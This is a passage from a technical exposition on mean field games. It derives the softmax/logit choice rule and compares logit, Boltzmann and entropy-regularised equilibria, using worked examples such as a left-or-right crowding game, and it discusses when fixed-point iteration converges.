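Since the errors are independent, the probability that all the other actions look worse is the product of these terms, $\exp\!\left(-s \sum_{u' \ne u} a_{u'}\right)$. The probability density of perceiving $u$ at exactly $z$ is the derivative of $\exp(-a_u s)$ with respect to $z$, which equals $\frac{s}{\alpha}\, a_u \exp(-a_u s)$. The agent chooses $u$ if both things happen for some $z$, so we multiply the two expressions and integrate over all $z$. Changing the variable from $z$ to $s$ absorbs the factor $s/\alpha$ and leaves

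$$\Pr(\text{choose } u) = \int_0^\infty a_u \exp\!\left(-s \sum_{u'} a_{u'}\right) ds = \frac{a_u}{\sum_{u'} a_{u'}} = \frac{\exp(Q(u)/\alpha)}{\sum_{u'} \exp(Q(u')/\alpha)}.$$

This is the softmax rule, and the temperature $\alpha$ is the scale of the errors, in the same units as reward. Economists call it the logit rule and usually write it in terms of the precision, $\lambda = 1/\alpha$. With two actions, the agent picks the better one with probability $1/(1 + e^{-d/\alpha})$, where $d$ is the difference between their values.

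The main argument for the Gumbel distribution is that few others give such a simple formula. Normally distributed errors give the probit rule, whose curve for two actions looks much the same. Goeree and colleagues show that any independent and identically distributed errors give a curve that rises with $d$ and passes through one half at $d = 0$, because either error is equally likely to be the larger one.

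### Noisy agents in the left-or-right game

In the left-or-right game with $b = 0.5$, left is better than right by $1.5 - 2m$. If all agents choose by softmax, the share going left must satisfy

$$m = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(1.5 - 2m)/\alpha)}.$$

As $m$ rises from 0 to 1, the right-hand side falls but stays between 0 and 1, so the equation has exactly one solution. The solution has no closed formula, but trial and error finds it quickly.

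| α | Share going left | Left pays | Right pays | Exploitability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (coin toss) | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.58 | −0.08 | −0.42 | 0.14 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | −0.16 | −0.34 | 0.057 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | −0.21 | −0.29 | 0.026 | −0.23 |
| 0 (Nash) | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Noise biases the outcome toward an even split. For small $\alpha$, the share of agents going left falls short of 0.75 by about $0.55\alpha$. This leaves left slightly better than right, which gives agents a reason to favour it that they lack at the Nash equilibrium. Agents choose left at odds of three to one only if it is better by $\alpha \ln 3$, or about $1.1\alpha$, so the share going left adjusts until left has approximately that advantage.

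The agents' responses to one another also offset much of the noise. A single noisy agent joining a population at the exact Nash equilibrium would go left half the time at any temperature above zero, because both sides would be equally good. When all agents are noisy, fewer go left than at the Nash equilibrium, which makes left more attractive and draws some of them back. At $\alpha = 0.1$, 71% go left.

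Apart from the coin toss, exploitability in the table never exceeds about $0.28\alpha$, and the same bound holds for any softmax choice between two actions. The agent picks the worse action, and so loses $d$, with probability $1/(1 + e^{d/\alpha})$. Its expected loss is small when $d$ is small, because each mistake loses little, and also when $d$ is large, because mistakes are rare. The expected loss is highest at $d \approx 1.28\alpha$, where it is about $0.28\alpha$.

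The last column shows that mistakes can help a population. At every positive, finite temperature, the average reward in this game is higher than at the Nash equilibrium, and it is highest at $\alpha \approx 0.49$. Agents who go right by mistake get a lower reward themselves, but they reduce crowding on the left. The effect is larger in the mean field prisoner's dilemma, where a defector always receives 1 more than a cooperator. At $\alpha = 1$, 27% of agents cooperate, and the average reward is 0.81, compared with 0 at the Nash equilibrium. The share of cooperators never exceeds one half at any temperature, because defection always gives the higher reward.

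### Several steps, and what agents know about their later mistakes

An action early in a longer game is worth more or less depending on what the agent does later, so a model of noisy agents has to specify which future they have in mind. Eich and colleagues extended quantal response equilibrium to mean field games with two different answers. Both begin with the response set, the set of errors that make an action look best:

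$$\mathcal{R}_{t,x,u} = \{\varepsilon : Q_t(x,u) + \varepsilon(u) > Q_t(x,u') + \varepsilon(u') \text{ for all } u' \neq u\}.$$

The probability $\pi_t(u \mid x)$ is the chance that the errors fall in the response set of $u$. In the left-or-right game at $\alpha = 1$, for instance, the response set of left contains all pairs of errors in which the error for right is less than the error for left plus 0.33, which happens 58% of the time. In equilibrium, the resulting policy must produce the same mean field that was used to calculate the values $Q$.

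For their first version, Eich and colleagues take $Q$ to be the value of an action if the agent goes on using its own noisy policy:

$$Q^\pi_t(x,u) = r(x,u,\mu_t) + \sum_{x'} p_t(x' \mid x,u,\mu_t) \sum_{u'} \pi_{t+1}(u' \mid x')\, Q^\pi_{t+1}(x',u').$$

The Bellman recursion now uses an average over the actions the agent will actually take instead of a maximum. With Gumbel noise, the resulting equilibrium is the mean field form of what economists call the logit equilibrium. It follows the approach of *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998), which treats a player at each decision point as if it were a separate agent with its own errors. Agents in a logit equilibrium know how often they will make errors later, though not on which occasions, and they avoid situations in which an error would greatly reduce their payoff.

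The second version keeps the maximum, so $Q$ is the value of an action if the agent plays optimally from then on. With Gumbel noise, this gives the Boltzmann equilibrium. Its agents make errors at every step but expect to make none in the future. This is inconsistent, because they forecast the mean field correctly and so allow for everyone else's future errors.

The Boltzmann equilibrium came from an effort to stabilize a learning algorithm and had little to do with human error. In *Learning Mean-Field Games*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2019) wanted a stable algorithm for advertisers who bid repeatedly in online auctions. Their agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action assuming optimal play afterward. When the agents chose the action with the highest estimated value, dividing probability evenly among ties, small errors in the estimates led to large changes in behavior,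 so Guo and colleagues used softmax as a smooth substitute. Cui and Koeppl later defined the corresponding equilibrium for games of fixed length.

The two versions give the same result in the original left-or-right game, because nothing an agent does after the first step matters. Suppose instead that agents who go left must still collect their bonus of 0.5 at $t = 1$, and can fail to do so. At $\alpha = 1$, they collect it only 62% of the time, so it is worth 0.31 on average. Agents in the logit equilibrium take this into account, and 55% of them go left. Agents in the Boltzmann equilibrium count on the full 0.5, and 58% go left, although they fail to collect it just as often. In a game with two actions, the values that the two versions assign to an action against the same mean field can differ by up to $0.28\alpha$ for each later decision, so the difference can grow with the length of the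 game.

Eich and colleagues compared the two versions in a game based on rock, paper, scissors. Agents move between three states over several steps. They gain from the share of the population that their state beats and lose from the share that beats it, and a move is more likely to fail when its destination is crowded. With equal stakes for all three pairings, choosing at random would be an equilibrium at every temperature, so Eich and colleagues made two of the pairings count ten times as much as the third. In a single round with these stakes, the Nash equilibrium puts 10/21 of the agents on rock, 10/21 on scissors and 1/21 on paper. In the full game, the two versions gave the same first-step probabilities at very low and very high temperatures but different ones in between. They also differed in an epidemic game at $\alpha = 1$.

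If the errors stand for real but unmodelled rewards, an agent should value having a choice, because it can expect to pick whichever option it turns out to like most. Neither version includes this benefit, but the entropy-regularised equilibrium does. *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* (2026) instead changes the noisy agents' objective, combining quantal response with risk aversion. It cites earlier work by Goeree and others, which argued that the two together describe human decisions better than either alone.

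### Existence and the two extremes of temperature

Eich and colleagues proved that a logit equilibrium exists at every temperature above zero if rewards and transition probabilities are continuous in the mean field. Cui and Koeppl had already proved the same for the Boltzmann equilibrium. The proof is shorter than the one for Nash equilibrium. It maps each policy to a new one by computing the mean field the policy produces, then the action values, then the softmax of those values. This map is continuous because the mean field and the values come from finitely many sums, products and, in the Boltzmann case, maxima, and softmax never divides by zero. The set of policies is closed, bounded and convex, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem the map leaves at least one policy unchanged, and that policy is an equilibrium.

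The proof does not need Kakutani's theorem, because a softmax agent has only one response to each mean field, and that response changes gradually.

As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, every equilibrium approaches the policy that picks all actions with equal probability. Rewards in these games are bounded, so the values $Q$ are too. Therefore $Q/\alpha$ shrinks to zero, and $\exp(Q/\alpha)$ approaches 1 for every action.

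As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria. If an action is worse than the best one by $g > 0$, softmax gives it a probability of at most $e^{-g/\alpha}$, which goes to zero. In the limit, agents therefore choose only optimal actions at the last step. The values at the previous step then become the values under optimal play, so agents choose only optimal actions there too, and so on back to the first step. The logit and Boltzmann values therefore agree in the limit. Cui and Koeppl also showed that at a low enough temperature, a Boltzmann equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game with finitely many agents, if there are enough of them.

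Some Nash equilibria may not be limits of noisy equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey proved for finite games that softmax equilibria approach only a subset of the Nash equilibria. They also proved that in almost all games, we reach a single Nash equilibrium if we start from the uniform policy at infinite temperature and follow the softmax equilibrium as the temperature falls to zero. For example, if we add a bonus of 0.1 for going left to the version of the left-or-right game in which agents want company, everyone going left and everyone going right are both Nash equilibria. At a high temperature, slightly more than half go left because of the bonus. As the temperature falls, this majority attracts more agents, and in the limit everyone goes left.

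A single temperature can still allow several equilibria. Without the bonus, at $\alpha = 0.25$, the share going left in this game can be 2%, 50% or 98%. The equilibrium is unique only once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5.

### Duplicate actions attract extra choice

Suppose the right side of the left-or-right game has two doors that lead to the same place. Nothing of substance has changed, and the Nash equilibrium still sends 75% of agents left. But softmax now counts the right side twice:

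$$m = \frac{1}{1 + 2\exp(-(1.5 - 2m)/\alpha)}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the share going left drops from 58% to 47%, even though left is better by more than 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it drops from 71% to 68%. The second door acts like an extra reward of $\alpha \ln 2$ for going right, and $k$ doors act like an extra $\alpha \ln k$. With enough doors, almost nobody goes left. Similarly, an epidemic model that listed "stay in and read" and "stay in and cook" as separate actions would predict more people staying at home than one that listed only "stay in".

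The cause is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which *Homogeneity Bias* lists as a property of the logit rule. The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the values of those two actions, so a new door on the right reduces the probabilities of going left and of using the old door by the same proportion. A different error distribution does not solve the problem if the errors are still independent and identically distributed. When all three actions have equal values, each has probability one third by symmetry, so the two doors on the right attract two thirds of the agents whether the errors are Gumbel or normal. The second door gives the right side another chance of a large positive error.

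One remedy is to let similar actions share some of their error. If the agent misjudges both doors by the same amount, they always look equally good, and the share going left returns to 58%. The nested logit model also allows actions to share only part of their error. It groups similar actions into nests, and $k$ identical actions in a nest count as $k^\kappa$ actions, where $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower the more error they share. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, 53% of agents go left. The modeller has to decide which actions are similar and how similar they are. Haile and colleagues proved that if errors can depend on one another in any way, a modeller can choose errors that fit any behavior in a given game.

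Another remedy is to give the actions unequal weights. Cui and Koeppl allow a prior policy $q$, so that agents choose each action $u$ with probability proportional to $q(u)\exp(Q(u)/\alpha)$. If left has a weight of one half and each door has a weight of one quarter, adding the second door no longer changes the probability of going left. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the agents' policy approaches the prior instead of the uniform distribution. This remedy too relies on the modeller to recognise the duplicates.

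A third possibility is to split the decision in two, so that agents first choose a side and then, if they go right, a door. This also brings the share going left back to 58%, but the prediction now depends on whether we describe the same options as one decision or two. McKelvey and Palfrey noted in 1998 that their equilibrium for games with several steps violates the principle that such changes in description should not matter. They did not see this as only a defect, because people in some experiments had also played differently when the description of a game changed in inessential ways.

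### Changing the scale of rewards

Multiplying all rewards by 10 doesn't change the Nash equilibria, but it affects softmax agents in the same way as dividing their temperature $\alpha$ by 10. In the left-or-right game with $\alpha = 1$, multiplying the rewards by 10 raises the share of agents going left from 58% to 71%.

Whether this is a fault depends on why the numbers changed. If a modeller switches from dollars to dimes, $\alpha$ should be converted too, since it is in units of reward. But if the stakes really are ten times as high, the model predicts that agents will come closer to the Nash equilibrium, and this prediction can be wrong. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior*, tested it in two-player games with two actions each and found little support for it.

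The scale problem also arises, less obviously, in games with many time steps. Suppose we split each day of an epidemic model in half. A decision to stay at home then covers half as much time, so its burden and the risk it prevents are each about half as large. The difference between the values of the two actions roughly halves, and agents with the same temperature $\alpha$ choose more randomly in every state. A temperature that fits a model with daily decisions will therefore not fit the same model with hourly decisions.

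A smooth choice rule that is unaffected by the scale of rewards must either change when a constant is added to every reward or not depend on rewards at all. If a rule for two actions is unaffected by such constants, it depends only on the difference $d$ between the two rewards. If it is also unaffected by scale, it must give the same probability for $d = 0.001$ as for $d = 1$. It then either jumps at $d = 0$, as exact maximisation does, or gives each action probability $1/2$ whatever the rewards are. Luce's rule is unaffected by scale but changes with added constants, while softmax does the reverse.

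A modeller could make $\alpha$ proportional to the range of rewards in the game, but then real increases in stakes would have no effect. *Endogenous quantal response equilibrium* (Friedman, 2020) lets players choose their own precision $\lambda$ at a cost, taking the behavior of the others as given. Stakes still affect behavior, but the effect also depends on the precision players choose. For example, a player whose options differ greatly already makes few mistakes and has little reason to choose more precision. The modeller has to specify a cost function instead of a single number, which gives the model more freedom to fit data. Another option is to put the noise into agents' beliefs about the crowd and let them maximise exactly given those beliefs. The scale of rewards would then have no effect, because it does not change which action is best.

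### One temperature for a mixed population

A mean field game represents the whole population by one agent, so these models normally give everyone the same $\alpha$. *Homogeneity Bias* points out that we should expect members of a large population to differ in how often they make mistakes. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey found that their model fitted significantly better when they allowed for such differences.

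Averaging the temperatures does not solve this. Suppose half the agents in the left-or-right game have $\alpha = 0.1$ and the other half have $\alpha = 1$. With $b = 0.5$, about 68% of them go left, the same share as if every agent had $\alpha = 0.20$, although the average is 0.55. If the bonus rises to $b = 1$, about 79% go left, which corresponds to a common temperature of 0.31. Fitting a single $\alpha$ to the first game would therefore give the wrong prediction for the second, even though every agent follows softmax exactly and keeps the same temperature.

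*Quantal Response* shows that a representative agent can stand for a population whose members differ in how noisy they are, but the model must allow that agent's errors to be dependent across actions, even if each real agent's errors are independent. Softmax is derived from independent Gumbel errors, so it generally describes a population correctly only if all its members are equally noisy.

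## Agents who gain from randomising

Agents who maximise exactly also choose by softmax if they receive, on top of the ordinary reward, a bonus for spreading their choices over several actions. In an entropy-regularised equilibrium, every agent maximises the sum of the two against the mean field that they all produce. The result is the same as in quantal response equilibrium for a single decision, but it can differ over several steps because agents who gain from randomising also value the chance to randomise later.

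### A bonus for entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a policy in state $x$ at time $t$ it is

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_t(\cdot \mid x)) = -\sum_u \pi_t(u \mid x) \log \pi_t(u \mid x),$$

with natural logarithms. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, if the agent picks each of $n$ actions equally often. A coin toss has an entropy of 0.693. The objective that Eich and colleagues use adds to the expected reward $J$ a bonus of $\alpha$ times the entropy at every step:

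$$J_\alpha(\hat\pi, \pi) = J(\hat\pi, \pi) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathcal{H}(\hat\pi_t(\cdot \mid x_t))\right].$$

An entropy-regularised equilibrium is a policy $\pi^*$ that maximises $J_\alpha(\cdot, \pi^*)$. The temperature $\alpha$ is now the amount of reward an agent will give up for one more unit of entropy. Cui and Koeppl proved that such an equilibrium exists under the same conditions as a Boltzmann equilibrium.

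To see where softmax comes from, take one decision with action values $Q(u)$. Let $Z = \sum_u \exp(Q(u)/\alpha)$, and let $\sigma(u) = \exp(Q(u)/\alpha)/Z$ be the softmax policy. Taking logarithms gives $Q(u) = \alpha \log \sigma(u) + \alpha \log Z$, and putting this into the objective gives

$$\sum_u \pi(u) Q(u) + \alpha \mathcal{H}(\pi) = \alpha \log Z - \alpha \sum_u \pi(u) \log \frac{\pi(u)}{\sigma(u)}.$$

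The last sum is the relative entropy of $\pi$ with respect to $\sigma$, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if $\pi = \sigma$. Softmax is therefore the only optimal policy, and the maximum value is $\alpha \log Z$, known as the log-sum-exp. The optimal policy gives every action positive probability, however bad the action is, because entropy increases at an infinite rate as an action's probability rises from zero.

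### The soft Bellman recursion

At the last step of a game, an agent faces exactly this problem, with $Q$ equal to the immediate reward. Arriving in a state at that step is therefore worth the log-sum-exp of the rewards available there. Working backward, we get the ordinary Bellman recursion with the maximum replaced:

$$\tilde Q_t(x,u) = r(x,u,\mu_t) + \sum_{x'} p_t(x' \mid x,u,\mu_t)\; \alpha \log \sum_{u'} \exp\!\left(\tilde Q_{t+1}(x',u')/\alpha\right).$$

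The agent chooses by softmax of these soft action values. Akbaş and colleagues note that the log-sum-exp lies between the value of the best action and that value plus $\alpha \log n$, where $n$ is the number of actions. It reaches the upper limit when all actions are equally good, and it approaches the value of the best action as $\alpha$ goes to zero.

The objective also limits how far these agents can be from a Nash equilibrium. At the regularised equilibrium, an agent's own policy earns at least as much, counting bonuses, as an ordinary best response. Its bonuses total at most $\alpha T \log n$, so its exploitability, the extra reward it could get by switching to the best response, is also at most $\alpha T \log n$. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) proves the corresponding bound for a single agent who discounts the future, with $1/(1-\gamma)$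 in place of $T$. The bound can be loose. In the left-or-right game, where only one decision matters, it is $0.69\alpha$, while exploitability never exceeds about $0.28\alpha$.

### Three values for one state

Suppose a state offers two actions, worth 1 and 0, and $\alpha = 1$. An agent that chooses by softmax takes the better one with probability 0.731. How much it is worth to reach this state depends on the equilibrium:

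| Equilibrium | What the agent counts on | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | optimal play from here on | 1 |
| Logit | its own noisy play | 0.731 |
| Entropy-regularised | its own random play plus the bonus | 1.313 |

The last two values differ by 0.582, the entropy of a 73–27 split. In general, the soft value is the average reward under softmax plus $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy. An agent who never errs values the state less than the entropy-regularised agent does, but more than the logit agent does.

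All three agents behave alike once they are in the state, but they can differ in how willing they are to go there. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms, one with a single action worth 0.5 and one with two actions worth 0 each. No action in either room is worse than another, so both kinds of quantal response agent value the rooms at 0.5 and 0, and they pick the second with probability 0.38. The regularised agent values the second room at $\log 2 = 0.693$ because it can randomise between the two actions, and it picks that room with probability 0.55 even though it will earn nothing there.

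This result depends on how the modeller lists the actions. Many models give every state the same set of actions, so the first room would need a second action. If that action is so bad that almost nobody takes it, the comparison barely changes. If it duplicates the first action, the first room also gains 0.693, and the probability of choosing the second room falls back to 0.38. Duplicate actions distort any softmax choice that includes them, and here they also raise the value of every state that leads to them.

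In a game, crowding offsets some of the difference. In one version of the left-or-right game, agents who go left must still collect their bonus of 0.5 and may fail to do so, while agents who go right have no further choice. At $\alpha = 1$, 66% go left in the entropy-regularised equilibrium, compared with 55% in the logit equilibrium and 58% in the Boltzmann equilibrium. The entropy-regularised share is higher because the later choice makes going left worth more to agents who gain from randomising. If agents on the right also had two actions, both without effect, that share would drop to 55%.

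### Quantal response as an approximation

Eich and colleagues proved that the logit equilibrium follows from a first-order approximation of the soft recursion. Let $g(Q) = \alpha \log \sum_u \exp(Q(u)/\alpha)$ be the soft value of a state. If $Q(u)$ rises slightly, $g$ rises by the softmax probability $\sigma(u)$ times that amount. A first-order approximation treats these rates as constant all the way from $Q$ to the point where every action is worth zero. There the soft value is $g(0) = \alpha \log n$, so

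$$g(Q) \approx \sum_u \sigma(u)\, Q(u) + \alpha \log n.$$

The sum is the value that a logit agent assigns to the state. Dropping $\alpha \log n$ at this step and every earlier one produces the logit recursion. In the example with action values 1 and 0, the approximation gives $0.731 + 0.693 = 1.424$, compared with the exact 1.313. The approximation replaces $\alpha \mathcal{H}(\sigma)$ in the exact formula with $\alpha \log n$, so it gives the agent the full bonus for a uniform choice, however uneven its actual choice is.

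Eich and colleagues treat $\alpha \log n$ as an error term that vanishes as $\alpha$ goes to zero. In their games this term does not affect behavior at any temperature $\alpha$, because every state offers the same $n$ actions. The term therefore adds the same amount to the value of every action, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The two kinds of agent behave differently because of the remaining error, $\alpha(\log n - \mathcal{H}(\sigma))$, which varies from state to state. With two actions valued at 1 and 0, this error is 0.111 at $\alpha = 1$ and peaks at about 0.17 near $\alpha = 0.4$. It vanishes at low temperatures because $\alpha$ is small, and at high temperatures because the choice becomes nearly uniform.

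### Rock, paper, scissors

Eich and colleagues' modified game of rock, paper, scissors shows the same pattern in a full equilibrium. All agents begin in a separate starting state. At each step an agent names rock, paper or scissors as its destination. If a share $\mu$ of the population is already there, the move succeeds with probability $1 - \mu$, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The first move always succeeds, because all three states are still empty. The rewards use weights of 10, 1 and 10 for the three pairings:

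$$\begin{aligned}
r(\text{rock}) &= -10\,\mu(\text{paper}) + \mu(\text{scissors}),\\
r(\text{paper}) &= -10\,\mu(\text{scissors}) + 10\,\mu(\text{rock}),\\
r(\text{scissors}) &= -\mu(\text{rock}) + 10\,\mu(\text{paper}).
\end{aligned}$$

If a third of the population is in each state, rock receives $-3$, paper 0 and scissors 3, so choosing at random is not a Nash equilibrium.

Eich and colleagues compared the probabilities of the first move over a range of temperatures. The entropy-regularised equilibrium and the other two all give a uniform choice at very high temperatures and approach the same Nash equilibrium as the temperature falls to zero. At temperatures in between, the three give different probabilities. In a version that Cui and Koeppl had studied, with different weights and only one decision that matters, the entropy-regularised and Boltzmann equilibria coincided. This fits the explanation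 that the differences come entirely from how agents value their later choices.

The agreement at high temperatures again requires every state to have the same number of actions. In the example with two rooms, a quantal response agent's probability of choosing each room approaches one half as $\alpha$ grows. The regularised agent's probability of choosing the room with two actions approaches two thirds, because the agent spreads its probability evenly over the three possible sequences of choices.

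### Habits and other regularisers

Cui and Koeppl's more general objective replaces the bonus with a penalty for departing from a prior policy $q$, which we can think of as a habit:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(x_t,u_t,\mu_t) - \alpha \log \frac{\pi_t(u_t \mid x_t)}{q_t(u_t \mid x_t)}\right].$$

On average, the penalty at each step is $\alpha$ times the relative entropy of the policy with respect to the habit. The earlier derivation still holds if $q(u)\exp(Q(u)/\alpha)$ replaces $\exp(Q(u)/\alpha)$ in both the softmax and the log-sum-exp. Suppose the agents in the original left-or-right game, with $b = 0.5$, have a habit of going right 80% of the time. At $\alpha = 1$, 36% of them go left, compared with 58% without the habit. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the habit matters much less, and 65% go left instead of 71%.

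If the habit is to choose uniformly among $n$ actions, the penalty equals $\alpha(\log n - \mathcal{H})$, so the new objective is the old one minus $\alpha \log n$ per step. When all states have the same number of actions, this constant lowers the values but doesn't change behavior. The state with actions worth 1 and 0 is now worth 0.620, the average reward of 0.731 minus a penalty of 0.111. When the number of actions varies between states, behavior changes too. In the example with two rooms, choosing uniformly within each room incurs no penalty, so the rooms are worth 0.5 and 0, and the agent picks the second with probability 0.38, as a quantal response agent would.

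Entropy is only one possible choice. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2020), in *Q-Learning in Regularized Mean-field Games*, subtract a function $\Omega(\pi)$ from the reward, where $\Omega$ can be any smooth function that is strongly convex. Strong convexity means that $\Omega$ curves upward at least as fast as some quadratic, so there is always one best mixture of actions, and it shifts gradually as the action values change. Geist and colleagues show that the Bellman recursion keeps its form, with the maximum replaced by

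$$\Omega^*(Q) = \max_\pi \Big\{\sum_u \pi(u)Q(u) - \Omega(\pi)\Big\}.$$

Setting $\Omega = -\alpha\mathcal{H}$ gives the log-sum-exp. Another example in the paper uses squared probabilities, $\Omega(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\sum_u \pi(u)^2 - 1)$, and gives a rule called sparsemax, which can assign bad actions zero probability. If we multiply this $\Omega$ by $\alpha$, an agent with two actions whose values differ by $d$ picks the better one with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + d/(2\alpha)$, or with certainty once $d \ge \alpha$. In the left-or-right game with $b = 0.5$, the share going left is then $(0.75 + 0.5\alpha)/(1 + \alpha)$, or 62.5% at $\alpha = 1$. Softmax therefore follows from choosing entropy for $\Omega$, and a modeller who wants to describe people has to justify that choice.

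### What the entropy term could stand for

Entropy-regularised agents maximise exactly, plan to the end and forecast the population correctly. Only their objective has changed, through an added entropy term that rewards randomising. This term does not describe mistakes, because an agent that errs at random gains nothing from erring and has no reason to give up 0.5 for a room with two worthless actions. Whether the model describes bounded rationality therefore depends on what the entropy term represents.

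Taken literally, the regularisation term gives agents a strange taste for randomness. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes a regularised problem as an ordinary one with a modified reward that is no longer linear in the policy. The bonus depends on the probabilities an agent assigns to its actions, not on the action it takes, so two agents who do the same thing in the same state can receive different rewards because one was more likely to do it.

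A taste for variety makes more sense if the random errors of quantal response are real rewards that the model leaves out. With Gumbel errors, the highest perceived value on average equals the soft value, apart from a constant that is the same for every state. In the state with actions worth 1 and 0, such an agent earns 0.731 on average from the modelled rewards and gains another 0.582 by picking the action it happens to like. But this requires each action to have its own independent appeal, which is hard to believe when, for example, the actions are going through one of two doors that lead to the same place.

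The penalty for leaving a habit is easier to interpret as bounded rationality. The prior policy is the agent's habit, which it can follow without effort. Acting more deliberately takes effort, and $\alpha$ determines how much that effort reduces the agent's payoff. But relative entropy is a mathematically convenient measure of effort, and Cui and Koeppl did not need to show that mental effort takes this form, because they wanted approximate Nash equilibria. The modeller also has to know the habit. If the habit is uniform and every state has the same number of actions, the model predicts the same behavior as a taste for randomness, so data on choices cannot distinguish the two.

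Eich and colleagues also mention robustness against errors in the model. One version of this idea is exact. The entropy of a policy satisfies

$$\alpha \mathcal{H}(\pi) = \min_\nu \sum_u \pi(u)\, \alpha \log \frac{1}{\nu(u)},$$

where $\nu$ ranges over all probability distributions on the actions. We can picture an opponent who forecasts the agent's action with probabilities $\nu$, while the agent earns more the less likely the opponent thought its action was. The opponent does best by forecasting correctly, with $\nu = \pi$, and the agent protects itself by being hard to forecast. This is protection against one particular family of changes in reward, and it does not extend to every error in the rewards or the mean field. Anahtarci and colleagues have a different property in mind when they call regularisation robust, namely that the best policy changes gradually when the mean field does.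 For softmax, Akbaş and colleagues show that the changes in the action probabilities add up to at most $1/\alpha$ times the largest change in an action value.

That gradual response is a main reason why researchers on mean field games add entropy, and for this purpose the term needs no psychological meaning. Some proofs use it only as an intermediate step. *Mean Field Competition of Optimal Switching* (2026) studies a game that generally has no equilibrium without randomisation. Its proof adds entropy, shows that the regularised game has an equilibrium, and then lets the entropy weight go to zero to obtain a randomised equilibrium of the original game. *Equilibrium for Time-inconsistent Mean Field Games* (2026) takes the same approach to agents whose preferences change over time, so that each plays a kind of game against its later selves.

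Experiments with a single decision cannot distinguish these readings, because they all predict softmax choices. A choice between the two rooms could distinguish some of them. Quantal response agents and agents with a uniform habit do not choose the room with two worthless actions more than half the time at any temperature, whereas agents who value entropy for its own sake choose it more than half the time whenever $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.72.

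## Computing the equilibria when the model is known

An analyst who knows the rewards, the transition probabilities and the starting distribution can compute every step of the equilibrium loop exactly. The remaining task is to find a policy that the loop leaves unchanged. Repeating the loop finds one if agents respond gradually enough to changes in the population. Otherwise, the analyst can average over past rounds or limit how far the policy moves in each round. Most guarantees for these other methods cover only games with monotone rewards and transitions that don't depend on the population.

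### Repeating the loop with softened responses

Eich and colleagues give one algorithm, generalised fixed-point iteration, for computing Nash, logit, Boltzmann and entropy-regularised equilibria. It starts from some policy, usually the uniform one. Each round computes the mean field that the current policy produces, then the action values against that mean field, then a new policy from those values. For a Nash equilibrium, the new policy picks the best action. For the other three, it is the softmax of the action values defined for that equilibrium.

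A round takes little computation in a small game. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 time steps, the forward and backward recursions take about a million multiplications each. The difficulty is getting the rounds to converge, which they often fail to do with exact best responses.

The proof that they settle at high temperatures multiplies three numbers. Let the distance between two policies, or between two mean fields, be the sum of the absolute differences in probability, taken at the time and state where it is largest. Suppose two policies are a distance $\delta$ apart. The mean fields they produce are then at most $K_\mu \delta$ apart, for some constant $K_\mu$. The action values against those mean fields differ by at most $K_Q K_\mu \delta$, for another constant $K_Q$. Softmax turns a difference in values into a difference in probabilities at most $1/\alpha$ times as large. One full round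 therefore gives

$$\|\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi'_{\text{new}}\| \le \frac{K_Q K_\mu}{\alpha}\, \|\pi - \pi'\|.$$

If $\alpha > K_Q K_\mu$, the loop is a contraction and therefore converges. The constants exist whenever $r$ and $p$ are Lipschitz continuous in the mean field, because the mean fields and values of a finite game are computed with finitely many sums, products and maxima. In the regularised case the values also depend on $\alpha$, but $K_Q$ stays bounded as $\alpha$ grows because a log-sum-exp never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. Cui and Koeppl proved convergence for the Boltzmann and regularised equilibria. Eich and colleagues extended the proof to the logit equilibrium, where the constant must account for the policy's effect on the values both directly and through the mean field.

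### How high the temperature has to be

In the left-or-right game with $b = 0$, one round replaces the share going left, $m$, with

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(1-2m)/\alpha)}.$$

The slope of this function at the equilibrium, $m = 0.5$, is $-1/(2\alpha)$. A small error therefore changes sign each round, and its size is multiplied by $1/(2\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 1$ the error halves each round. At $\alpha = 0.25$ it doubles at first, until the population settles into a cycle in which 98% go left in one round and 2% in the next, which is hardly better than the cycle of exact best responses. The iteration contracts only for $\alpha$ above 0.5, and the general proof gives the same threshold, since $K_\mu = 1$ and $K_Q = 1/2$.

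Cui and Koeppl ran their experiments on a version of the game that punishes going right twice as heavily, so that left pays $-m$ and right pays $-2(1-m)$. For a game with $n$ actions and a prior policy $q$, their theorem guarantees convergence if

$$\alpha > \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\, K_Q K_\mu \left(\frac{q_{\max}}{q_{\min}}\right)^2,$$

where $q_{\max}$ and $q_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest probabilities in the prior. For this game with a uniform prior the bound is 1, and they observed convergence from about 0.7. Calculating the slope at the equilibrium puts the threshold at 0.73. The bound is higher because it treats both rewards as equally sensitive to the crowd, although the reward for going left is only half as sensitive.

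The bound becomes much more conservative in games with many actions or an uneven prior. With ten actions, the first factor is already 45. Neither that factor nor the one for the prior is necessary. A prior has the same effect as adding $\alpha \log q(u)$ to the value of each action, which does not make softmax more sensitive to changes in the values.

Even with better constants, the temperature the theorem requires can be very high in a long game, because small differences in the crowd may grow from step to step. In the epidemic game, which has 50 steps, differences between outbreaks grow by about half at each step when infection is rare. Yet Cui and Koeppl, who tried many temperatures, obtained their approximate equilibrium for this game at $\alpha = 0.07$. The theorem therefore helps little in choosing a temperature for such a game.

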